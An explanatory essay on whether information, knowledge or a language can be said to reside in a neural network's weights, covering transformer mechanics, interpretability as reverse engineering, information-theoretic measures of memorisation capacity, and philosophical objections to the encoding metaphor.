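# Whether information, knowledge or a language can be located in a neural network's weights, and the limits of the encoding and decoding metaphor

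## Weights, activations and codes

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, or parameters, and a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of them. A training procedure sets the weights by making small corrections over many examples, after which the network can translate a letter, answer a question about history or identify a cat in a photograph. The program around the weights contains no list of historical facts and no description of a cat, so people say that these things must be in the weights. They say that the network stores facts there, encodes knowledge or even has an inner language, and that interpretability researchers, who examine trained networks, are decoding it. Some of this may be literally true and some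 of it figurative, and telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how networks work.

### Numbers that stay and numbers that change

The smallest working part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. For example, a unit might have two inputs with weights 2 and −1, add a constant of −0.5 to the sum (the constant also counts as a weight), and replace any negative sum with zero. It produces 1.5 for the inputs 1 and 0, and 0 for the inputs 0 and 1. The three weights are the same in both cases. The outputs, 1.5 and 0, are activations, which are computed again for each new input to the network.

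Training starts from random weights. For a language model, the training program takes a stretch of real text, runs the network on the beginning of it and compares the prediction of what comes next with what actually comes next. A formula turns the mismatch into a single number, the loss $L$. Calculus then gives, for each weight $w$, the rate at which $L$ would change if that weight changed a little, and the program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

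$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The program repeats this step over an enormous amount of text. Each step only adjusts the weights so that some predictions improve slightly, without writing down any fact.

A model's weights normally stay fixed once training ends. *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge*, a news article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, explains that what a user tells a chatbot today is therefore lost when the next conversation begins, because it affected only the activations. The article describes a method that does change the weights, in which a model writes its own study material and is then trained further on it.

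### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A separate component, the tokeniser, splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a whole number from a fixed table. The network then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. These starting vectors are weights. The vectors then change as they pass through a stack of layers, and everything computed along the way is an activation.

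A layer has two parts. Attention moves material between positions in the text. In "The capital of France is", it lets the vector at "is" take something up from the vector at "France". For each position $i$ the network multiplies the current vector by three weight matrices (grids of weights) to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and uses the resulting scores to mix the values:

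$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. Engineers call the shares $a_{ij}$ "attention weights", but the name is misleading because they change with every input, which makes them activations. The actual weights are the three matrices and a fourth that maps the mixture back into the running vector.

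The feed-forward part works on each position alone. It multiplies the vector by one large weight matrix, applies a simple fixed function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The network adds the output of both parts to the running vector and goes on to the next layer. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the standard design, a vector goes through each layer once per pass. Looped transformers send it through the same layers several times. Raschka, a writer on machine learning, discussed them in September 2026 amid rumours about the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

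On a disk, all the weights of such a model are a file of numbers with some labels. The file does nothing by itself, and it does not determine how the numbers are used. The same six numbers can form a matrix that turns three inputs into two outputs or one that turns two inputs into three, depending on whether they are arranged as two rows of three or three rows of two. Atkinson (2024) writes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that the weights fully specify a network's behaviour "when paired with an architecture", which is the plan of layers and operations that the running program carries out. "It is in the weights" is therefore always short for "it is in the weights as used by a particular program", although the program is tiny compared with the weights and contains nothing about France.

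### Codes in the literal sense

Morse code pairs letters with signals, such as A with dot dash and N with dash dot. The letters and signals can each be identified without the code, since the alphabet is older than the telegraph and anyone can list short sequences of dots and dashes. People chose the pairings and could have chosen others. Dash dot dash dot is C in the international code and J in the older American one. A sender uses a table of these pairings to encode letters as signals, and a receiver with the same table decodes the signals back into letters. The table also determines what counts as a mistake. An operator who means A and taps dash dot has sent the wrong letter, however the receiver interprets it.

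Several codes of this kind are used alongside a neural network. One is the tokeniser's table, which pairs pieces of text with whole numbers and is used in both directions. Another is the list of names for an image classifier's outputs, where output 0 might stand for "airplane" and output 2 for "bird". This list is not in the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a public collection of pictures in ten classes, and gave every weight as plain text to Claude Opus 5.5, a language model that could not run the networks. In the usual order of the classes, vehicles occupy outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals the rest. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, and accuracy stayed at about 82%. Claude still found that those four outputs belonged together, but it named the classes by the usual order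 and misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted. This was a single run with a single model, but it illustrates a point that does not depend on repeating the result. The grouping can be found from the weights, but naming the classes correctly requires a list stored outside them.

It is much less clear whether the weights also contain a code. Such a code would pair the numbers in the weights with facts, concepts or sentences. Anyone with the file can list the numbers, but no one has listed what they would be paired with or set a rule for the pairing. When researchers write that a network "encodes" the gender of a noun, they often mean only that some of its numbers vary with the gender, which may be all they need. This is a much weaker claim than that the network contains a code like Morse, and some critics hold that talk of decoding makes no sense without an interpreter who already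 has the code.

### Information, knowledge, language

People use the same vocabulary to make three different claims. The most modest is that the weights contain information. NVIDIA, the chip maker, makes this claim when it says that training models to predict the next token "compresses a massive amount of data into their weights".

A stronger claim is that weights contain knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, write that a trained image classifier has millions of weights "that contain the knowledge about many object types across visual scenes". MIT's article says the weights of language models "contain the model's knowledge", and *Position*, a paper that urges researchers to treat collections of trained weights as a kind of data, describes them as "encoding" it. The phrase is so common that few people question it. Yet the main point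 of Lillicrap and Kording's paper is that someone can have all the weights and every elementary operation and still be unable to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Their phrase "contain the knowledge" therefore cannot mean that a person who opens the file acquires it. They also don't distinguish knowledge from information. A few paragraphs later, they describe the brain, which they liken to a network, as storing information from the world in "a distributed pattern of weight changes".

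The claim that there is a language in the weights is rarer and vaguer. Andrej Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0* calls weights a "human unfriendly language" in which training writes programs. Lillicrap and Kording also mention an "intermediate" language, but they mean a notation that people might one day invent to describe networks. Its existence would not show that the networks themselves had a language.

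None of these claims implies the next. Tree rings carry information about past rainfall, but nobody thinks the tree knows about the weather. A person can know how to swim without having words for what their legs are doing.

### Weights as a compiled program

The best case for talking about decoding comes from software. A programmer writes source text in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that hardly anyone can read. People who have only the binary can nevertheless work out what the program does and how. They call this reverse engineering. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a note of June 2022, proposed that trained networks are open to the same treatment, and that the parallel runs deep:

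| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron, or a direction in the space of activations |

This comparison answers a real objection, that a network accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by trying them out. Olah replies that the same is true of ordinary programs, which engineers understand anyway. They can do so because code, like a network's weights, is a finite description, and it is far shorter than a list of everything the program could do.

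The comparison also implies that the difficulty will lie in identifying the variables. An instruction such as `y = x + 5` explains nothing until the reader knows what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how one activation affects another, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what the activations stand for. The reverse engineer therefore has to start by dividing the activations, which correspond to a program's memory, into variables. Olah concedes that this is often hard because many single neurons respond to several unrelated things.

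Interpretability researchers took up the programme. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe networks as learning "parameters that implement neural algorithms". They propose studying a network as one would an engine or a piece of software, by taking it apart, guessing what each part does and testing the guess. They cite a success from 2023, when researchers trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. The researchers found that it used Fourier transforms, a method based on waves that they had not programmed into it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which takes apart the weights instead of the activations, still describes the field's aim as reverse engineering the machinery of networks.

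In one recent case the comparison is true. In autumn 2026 researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could write out the weights of a small network in a single reply, without training it. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the work in a three-day sprint at the Alan Turing Institute. One of Astra's networks plays a version of the arcade game Breakout, in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are not zero, and only six of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Two of these register the ball's direction of travel, and the other four work out where it will come down. The second layer then steers the paddle to that spot. Goworek and colleagues asked two language models, separately, to translate the weights back into Python without running the network. Both programs chose the same move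 as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both readings matched the design that Astra had described when it wrote the weights.

The weights of trained networks look different. A network that learned Breakout through ordinary training has almost no zero weights, and its weights have a typical size of 0.08, compared with 10 in Astra's. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games and showed Astra the weights, it recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed how the game worked. In a Whac-A-Mole game, for example, it found the nine holes but not the action that whacks the mole. Writing weights by hand also worked poorly for recognising handwritten digits. Astra's networks reached about 50% accuracy, while comparing each image with an average image of each digit reaches 82% and ordinary training reaches about 97%. According to the note, most of the tasks that people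 train networks for have no such program to compile.

### The missing source text

The comparison is weakest here, because a compiled binary had a source text and Astra's Breakout network had a plan, but a trained network had neither. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that no human wrote a blueprint, and that networks are grown rather than built. The difference matters even to engineers who never see a binary's source. Because the source existed, even if it has since been lost, there is a fact about which variables the programmer had in mind, and a recovered text can be right or wrong about them.

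Karpathy's *Software 2.0* contains the best reply. It argues that a trained network does have source code, consisting of the training data and the architecture, and that training is the compiler that turns them into a binary. This describes engineers' current work well, since they improve the product by editing the data. But it changes what "source" means. C code specifies a procedure, and the compiler has to preserve what that procedure does. Labelled photographs specify which answers are wanted but leave the procedure open, so two training runs from different random starting points end with different weights. Someone who recovered this kind of source would have the photographs but still not know how the network tells a cat from a dog.

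Reverse engineering can work without a source text. Early programmers sometimes wrote machine instructions directly, and others could still work out what their programs did. Nobody wrote the clock-arithmetic network, yet researchers worked out its method. Reverse engineering does need structure in the weights that a shorter description can capture, and preferably only one such description. But *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that the field's own criteria do not single out one explanation of a given behaviour. Different parts of a network could reproduce the same behaviour, one part could bear several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal states. Different source texts can also compile to the same binary, but only one of them is the text the programmer actually wrote. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that every network has one ideal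 explanation of its own behaviour, given by its internal computations, and that a good account must match the activations layer by layer as well as the final output. This test is stricter than comparing outputs, but it may not leave only one candidate.

The description might also be long. Lillicrap and Kording point out that three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, whereas nobody has written down the rules of good play in Go. They suspect that recognising ordinary objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that can't be derived from others, such as that balloons are rubber or foil, that clowns carry them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. If they are right, there is no compact program to recover for much of what training puts into the weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope otherwise. They conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks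 learn when they generalise. They call this the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", and think mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

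## What it means for weights to contain information

A trained network's weights may contain information even if there is no compact program to recover from them. This is the easiest claim about weights to state exactly, because information has a unit, the bit. Claude Shannon, an engineer at Bell Labs, published the theory in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948. He wanted to know how much traffic a telegraph or telephone line could carry, and he set meaning aside at the start. Messages often refer to things in the world, he wrote, but this is irrelevant to the engineering problem, where all that matters is that the sender selects one message from a set of possible ones.

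In this theory an outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit, and one of eight equally likely outcomes carries 3. The entropy $H(X)$ is the average over all outcomes, and it measures how uncertain someone is about $X$ before finding out:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{1}{p(x)}$$

The mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which seeing $Y$ reduces that uncertainty:

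$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X \mid Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains, on average, for someone who has seen $Y$. Suppose wet and dry years are equally common, and a tree grows a wide ring in nine wet years out of ten and a narrow one in nine dry years out of ten. Someone who hasn't seen the ring is 1 bit uncertain about whether the year was wet or dry. Someone who has seen it is 0.47 bits uncertain, so the ring carries 0.53 bits about the rainfall. The figure would be the same for a species that grew wide rings in dry years just as reliably. Mutual information measures how closely two things vary together, so it provides no standard for calling a ring a mistake, the way a telegraph operator makes a mistake by tapping the wrong letter.

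### Measuring a network that no longer changes

These formulas need probabilities, and a finished network provides few. A particular file of weights is fixed, so its entropy and its mutual information with anything else are both zero. Measuring the mutual information between a network's inputs and outputs doesn't help either. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, point out that a trained network's input completely determines its output, which makes this mutual information infinite for inputs that vary continuously. It would also be infinite for an untrained network with random weights.

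The mutual information $I(D;W)$ between a training dataset $D$ and the resulting weights $W$ has a definite value if we imagine repeating the training on many datasets, each drawn at random, so that $D$ and $W$ both vary. But this value describes the training procedure, while people who say that a model's weights contain information usually mean one particular set of weights.

Achille and colleagues therefore use description length. They ask how many bits it takes to write the weights down precisely enough for the network to go on working. Some weights can change a good deal without any effect on the loss, and a description can leave those vague. Others have to be exact. The definition uses two probability distributions over the weights. $P$, which the researcher chooses before seeing the data, fixes the code. $Q$, chosen afterwards, describes the range in which the weights may vary. The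 researcher then looks for the $Q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim Q}[L(w)] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

The first term is the average loss. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $Q$ departs from $P$ and is used here as the length of the description. The number $\beta$ sets how much each bit of that length counts relative to the loss.

For a single weight, let $P$ be a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1. If the weight makes no difference to the loss, $Q$ can be the same curve, and the weight takes 0 bits to specify. If the network works only while the weight stays within about 0.01 of 1, $Q$ has to be a narrow curve around 1, and the weight takes 6.6 bits to specify. With a $P$ ten times as wide, the same weight with the same tolerance takes 9.3 bits.

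The amount of information in the weights therefore depends on a code that the researcher picks. Achille and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the choice to that of a unit of measurement. The comparison slightly understates the effect of the choice, since going from metres to feet multiplies every length by the same factor, while a different $P$ can make some weights take fewer bits to encode and others more. If $P$ is the average of the $Q$s over all possible datasets, the average information in the weights equals Shannon's mutual information, $I(D;W)$.

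### What training saves

Description length can also be applied to a passage of text, and then nobody has to look at the weights at all. A technique called arithmetic coding uses a language model's probabilities for the next token to compress text, spending about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits on a token with probability $p$. The receiver runs the same model and recovers the tokens one at a time. The whole passage costs

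$$\sum_{t} \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}$$

Suppose two models have the same architecture, and their training data differ only in that one set includes a particular 1,000-token passage. Encoding the passage with the model trained without it takes 3,000 bits, or 3 bits per token, as if each token had a probability of one in eight. Encoding it with the other model takes 100 bits, which corresponds to a typical probability of 93% per token. Training on the passage therefore supplied 2,900 bits.

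The two models run on the same program, and the programmers wrote it without knowing the passage, so the saving must come from the difference in weights. This is a good reason to say that the weights contain 2,900 bits about the passage. But a receiver who had the weights and the wrong architecture would save nothing, so the saving depends on the weights and the program together. The calculation uses only the model's probabilities for the passage, so it doesn't show where in the network the information is. The result would be the same if one layer held the whole text or if every weight had shifted slightly. The calculation also doesn't show whether a user could get the model to recite the passage.

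Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, turn this argument into a definition of memorisation. Their refinement concerns the model that supplies the first figure. Suppose the training data contain the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" with its 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply will find the answer cheap to encode even if it never saw this line, so a low cost is no evidence of memorisation. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model $\theta$ that stands for general competence:

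$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = H(x \mid \theta) - H(x \mid \theta, \hat\theta)$$

The second term uses whichever of the two models gives $x$ the higher probability. If the reference model can do the sum, both terms are small and the answer hardly counts as memorised. The result therefore depends on the choice of reference model, because a weak one makes ordinary competence look like memorisation.

### How many bits fit in a weight

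If the training data are random, there is no general skill to learn, so anything the network stores must be memorised. Researchers have therefore used random data to measure how much a network can store.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of invented people, each giving a date and city of birth, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work. A program drew these values from lists of known length, so each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information in addition to the person's name. They trained GPT-2-style language models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on up to 10 million of these people. From the loss on the names and facts alone, they calculated the minimum number of bits a network must hold to reach that loss. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best networks held about 2 bits per parameter,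 and none held more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the figure was about 1. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced the figure to 0.7.

Allen-Zhu and Li explain in a remark a second reason the facts had to be random. If the dataset were fixed in advance, a programmer could write it into the architecture, and the network would need no trainable weights. No calculation could then show that the weights had to hold anything. Drawing the facts at random after the design is complete rules this out.

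Morris and colleagues used meaningless strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, which comes to 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. They trained small networks on more and more strings and added up the savings in bits. At first a network memorised everything. Beyond a certain number of strings the total stopped rising, and they took this plateau as the network's capacity. A network with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of roughly 36,000 strings. Averaged over networks of different sizes, the capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights; the paper's headline figure is 3.6. Doubling the bits per weight therefore added very little capacity. They regard these values as lower bounds, since training may not find the best weights.

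Morris and colleagues then replaced the random strings with real text. Memorisation again rose until the data outgrew the networks' capacity, and around that point the networks began to do better on text they hadn't seen. One explanation they offer is that a network without room for every passage has to use what the passages have in common.

The two studies get different figures, 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, because they gave the networks different work and counted different things. Every token in a random string counts, but only the names and facts in a biography do, even though the network also has to learn English sentences and produce the right fact in whatever wording comes up. Allen-Zhu and Li found slightly lower figures when each person had only one fixed biography, which they attribute to capacity used to memorise sentence structure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats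 the two results as the ends of a range, from 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to a task in which the network had to learn random labels and got about 0.78, so the figure varies even among transformers.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. They attribute earlier findings of a fixed number of bits per weight to short training and too little tuning. They used random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France" as facts and searched for the smallest one-layer transformer that got every triple right, allowing up to 40,000 passes over the data. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the necessary width $d$ of the network (the length of its vectors) grew only with the logarithm of the number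 of facts $N$. Since the layer has about $12d^2$ weights, the bits stored per weight seem to keep rising with $N$, past any fixed number.

However, this count omits the network's table of starting vectors, which has one vector for every entity and relation. The table's entries are weights too, and in these experiments the table grows with the number of facts. If the number of entities rises in proportion to $N$, the facts contain on the order of $N \log N$ bits and the table has on the order of $N \log N$ entries, so the number of bits per weight is again roughly constant. The experiment does suggest that the table must hold most of the information once $N$ is large, because a layer with only about $(\log N)^2$ weights of ordinary precision is then too small to hold $N$ random facts.

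The theoretical results also depend on the precision of the weights. Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that a transformer needs only about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters to memorise $N$ facts. But $N$ independent yes-or-no answers amount to $N$ bits, so each parameter would have to store about $\sqrt{N}$ bits, whereas real weights have 16 or 32.

All of these experiments fill a network as full as they can. Ordinary language models are another matter, and Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, estimate how much those contain. Their method describes a model by a training history that reproduces it:

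1. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, the student. They also share the seed of a random-number generator, so both can produce the same numbered list of sample texts from the student.
2. The sender has a second model, the teacher, which trains on real data. The sender uses it to pick one sample from the list, in such a way that the picks follow the teacher's probabilities.
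3. The sender transmits the number of that sample. Both sides train their copy of the student on it and start again.

Each message takes roughly $\mathrm{KL}(Q_t \,\|\, P_t)$ bits, where $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution at that step and $P_t$ the student's, so it is short wherever the two models already agree. For language models with the usual balance between size and amount of training data, the messages add up to about 1 bit per parameter. Among models with the same loss, the larger ones have much shorter descriptions. Qiu and colleagues thus found no fixed relation between the size of a model and the information in it. Their figure is an upper limit on the information in the student, which only approximates the teacher, and a better code might give a shorter description. The receiver gets the weights by repeating the training, not by reading them from the messages, so no part of the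 description corresponds to any part of the network.

### Information without a place

It is tempting to think that if 2,900 bits are in the weights, each of them must be somewhere in particular. A simple cipher shows that this does not follow. Write a message in binary, and toss a fair coin for each digit to get a key of the same length. Then combine the two with the operation XOR, which gives 0 if two digits are the same and 1 if they differ:

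| Message | Key | Message XOR key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who has only the key has a list of coin tosses made without regard to the message, and so has 0 bits of information about it. Someone who has only the combined string is no better off. If its first digit is 1, the message may begin with 1 and the key with 0, or the other way round, and the coin makes these two cases fit equally well. With both strings, a person can apply XOR again and read the entire message. For a random message $M$ of 1,000 digits, a key $K$ and a combined string $C$,

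$$I(M;K) = 0, \qquad I(M;C) = 0, \qquad I(M;K,C) = 1000$$

Together, $K$ and $C$ contain 1,000 bits about the message, but neither string contains any of them alone. Each string by itself is just random digits, and each serves equally well as the key to the other, so the message is no more in $C$ than in $K$, even though someone made $C$ from the message.

Bits don't add up across the parts of a thing the way grams do. Two copies of a 1,000-bit message contain 1,000 bits each, but together they still contain only 1,000.

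The same effect appears in the mathematics of memorisation. Morris and colleagues prove that the information a model holds about each training example, summed over independent examples, can never exceed the information it holds about the whole dataset. The sum can be less. For example, a model that retained only whether two random binary digits were equal would hold 0 bits about either digit alone and 1 bit about the pair.

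Information in a network can have a specific location. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a recipe for a network that stores a string in one block of a weight matrix and uses a small circuit, made of a few other weights, to read it out. Anyone who knew the recipe could locate the string. Training doesn't follow such a recipe, and in ordinary networks, what a weight encodes depends at least somewhat on other weights. For example, if a network's units replace negative sums with zero, multiplying all the weights leading into a unit by 10 and dividing all those leading out of it by 10 leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The size of one of these weights therefore means little without the others.

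Total capacity doesn't show where a network stores facts either. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward parts from their networks and left only attention, the networks still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, provided that each fact came up 1,000 times in training. Attention can evidently hold facts without feed-forward parts. Only experiments on particular networks can show where facts end up when both parts are available.

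### Information for a given reader

Ciphers also bring out a limitation of Shannon's measure. An encrypted letter contains as much information about its subject as the original does, as long as unlimited computing power could break the encryption. For anyone who has to read the letter this is no comfort. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the reader's abilities into account. They represent the reader by a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Each rule $f$ takes an input $x$, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns probabilities for the possible values of $Y$. The usable information is the improvement that seeing $X$ makes to the best prediction available within $\mathcal{V}$:

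$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{f[x](y)}\right]$$

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller set, the result can be very different. In the example of one message digit, suppose a reader has both the key digit and the combined digit but may only multiply each by a number, add the results and turn the sum into a probability. This reader can't do better than guessing, so the usable information is 0 bits. A reader who may also multiply the two digits together can work out the message digit exactly, so the usable information is 1 bit. Probes, the small readouts that researchers train on a network's activations, are also readers restricted to a limited set of rules.

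Usable information differs from Shannon information in two ways that matter for networks. First, processing can increase it. Decrypting a letter adds nothing to the mutual information between the letter and its subject, but it gives a human reader much more usable information. Xu and colleagues see the layers of a network as doing something similar when they turn pixels into features from which a simple rule can predict a label. Second, usable information depends on direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises that $X$ may be a good guide to $Y$ for a given reader while $Y$ is a poor guide to $X$. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), the value for a single case can be negative, which happens when the reader would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

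In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They started from a puzzle about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules by playing against itself. The rules and the learning procedure are short, and anyone with enough time could run the procedure and obtain the weights. By the classical measures, then, the weights contain hardly any information beyond this short description. But they take up megabytes, and with them the program plays chess better than any human. Finzi and colleagues concluded that the classical measures go wrong because they are defined for an observer with unlimited computing power.

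They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and select the program $P^\star$ that makes the total description shortest:

$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P} \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

The length of this program, $|P^\star|$, is the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure an observer with time $T$ can find in them. The second term, evaluated at $P^\star$, measures what remains random to that observer. The output of a good random-number generator has almost no epiplexity, because within the time limit no program can do much better than treat it as noise.

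Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. The models quickly learned rule 15, which produces repeating patterns, and made no progress on rule 30. They kept improving slowly on rule 54, and only the data from that rule had high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short, so rule length can't explain the difference.

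The measurements are less precise than the definition. No one can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use trained networks instead. Their simplest estimate is the area between a network's loss curve during training and its final loss, which they acknowledge is not rigorous. The more careful estimate, which uses requential coding, is usually several times smaller, although the two mostly agree on which datasets have more structure. Epiplexity is also primarily a property of a dataset and an observer. It offers a plausible account of what AlphaZero's training added, but it doesn't assign an exact number of bits to a given file of weights.

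Defining the information in weights as "information for a given reader" concedes something to critics who think that decoding requires an interpreter. If the same weights contain different amounts of information for different readers, no amount belongs to the weights alone. This applies even to Shannon's measure, which gives the amount for a reader with unlimited computing power. Someone also has to choose $Y$ and provide examples of it before any amount can be calculated.

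Although the amount of information depends on the reader, anyone who calculates it correctly for a given $\mathcal{V}$ and $Y$ gets the same result. It is as real as the speed of a car, which also depends on what one measures it against. The reader doesn't have to be a person who already has the code. For the 1,000-token passage, the reader is the program that runs the network, and the 2,900 bits are there whether or not anyone understands how the weights produce them.

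The choice of program that reads the weights needs some limits, because a program with the passage written into it could print the passage whatever weights it received. Its output would then be no evidence that the weights contain the passage. Description lengths avoid this problem by also counting the length of the program, as epiplexity does. Capacity experiments avoid it by fixing the program before sampling the facts. With such safeguards, the claim that "the weights contain information for this program" can be true or false, and it is true for many trained networks.

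Allen-Zhu and Li's claim about bits of "knowledge" is still a claim about amounts. The people in their biographies don't exist, yet the date of birth of Anya Forger, one of their examples, counts for about 16 bits. A real person's date of birth would count for the same amount, and so would a wrong date that the training data repeated often enough.

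## Whether decoding presupposes a code

Allen-Zhu and Li could count the bits in an invented date of birth because they had drawn up the list of possible dates and knew which date belonged to which person. A telegraph operator likewise has the letters, the signals and the table that pairs them. Some psychologists and philosophers object that if a code is useful only to someone who already knows what the signals stand for, then codes in a brain or a machine can't explain how it came to know anything.

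The psychologist Mark Bickhard and the computer scientist Loren Terveen developed this objection in *Foundational Issues in Artificial Intelligence and Cognitive Science* (1996). They opposed "encodingism", the view that all of a mind's representations are encodings, inner states that represent things by corresponding to them. They accepted that ordinary codes can represent things. In Morse code, three dots can stand for the letter S because the operator already understands the letter, and the dots borrow their content from it. The problem arises for an inner symbol that would have to get its content from encoding alone, with nothing already understood to borrow from.

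The argument has four steps:

1. An encoding pairs the items of one domain with the items of another.
2. Only someone who already has both domains and the pairing can use it.
3. Encoding therefore passes on content that its user already has, and can't produce content that wasn't there before.
4. If all of a system's content consisted of encodings, something in the system would have to read them. The reader's own grasp of what they mean would consist of further encodings, which would need another reader, and so on without end.

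Philosophers call the imaginary inner reader a homunculus, or little man. The argument's conclusion is that encoding can't be how a system first comes to have content. *Encodingism is not just a bad metaphor* (Mirski and Bickhard, 2019) applies the argument to every model of cognition that relies on encodings, not only to models of the brain. That would include a theory on which a neural network knows things simply because its weights encode them.

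### Two domains and a pairing

Mirski and Bickhard were commenting on a paper that criticized the same idea in neuroscience. Brette's *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018) objected to the habit of saying that neurons encode whatever an experimenter varies, such as the direction of a sound. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published invited commentaries and a reply from Brette in 2019.

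Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, identify three properties in Brette's account of a code. The first is correspondence, as when a neuron's firing varies with the direction of a sound. The second is representation, meaning that the firing stands for the direction. The third is causality, meaning that a signal runs along a chain from encoder to decoder and so produces behaviour. Brette accepts that brains are full of correspondences but denies that these have the other two properties.

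Correspondences are easy to find, and few people would call all of them codes. Heart cells fire faster when a person runs, so a researcher could estimate running speed from their firing, yet hardly anyone thinks that the heart encodes it. In *Neural coding*, his reply to commentators, Brette (2019) quotes a narrower definition from one of them, Merker, who defines a code as a rule-governed correspondence between two domains in which other assignments would have worked as well. The example is the genetic code, which pairs triplets of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, with amino acids. Morse code also fits this definition, but the heart's firing does not, because a heart that slowed down whenever its owner ran would not supply enough blood.

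Merker's definition partly fits the inside of a trained network. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's outputs. Which unit responds to what is therefore arbitrary, as long as the next layer's weights match. The overall pattern of activations is less arbitrary, because networks tend to respond to similar inputs with similar activations. In Morse code, by contrast, S and H have similar signals, three dots and four, although the letters have nothing particular in common.

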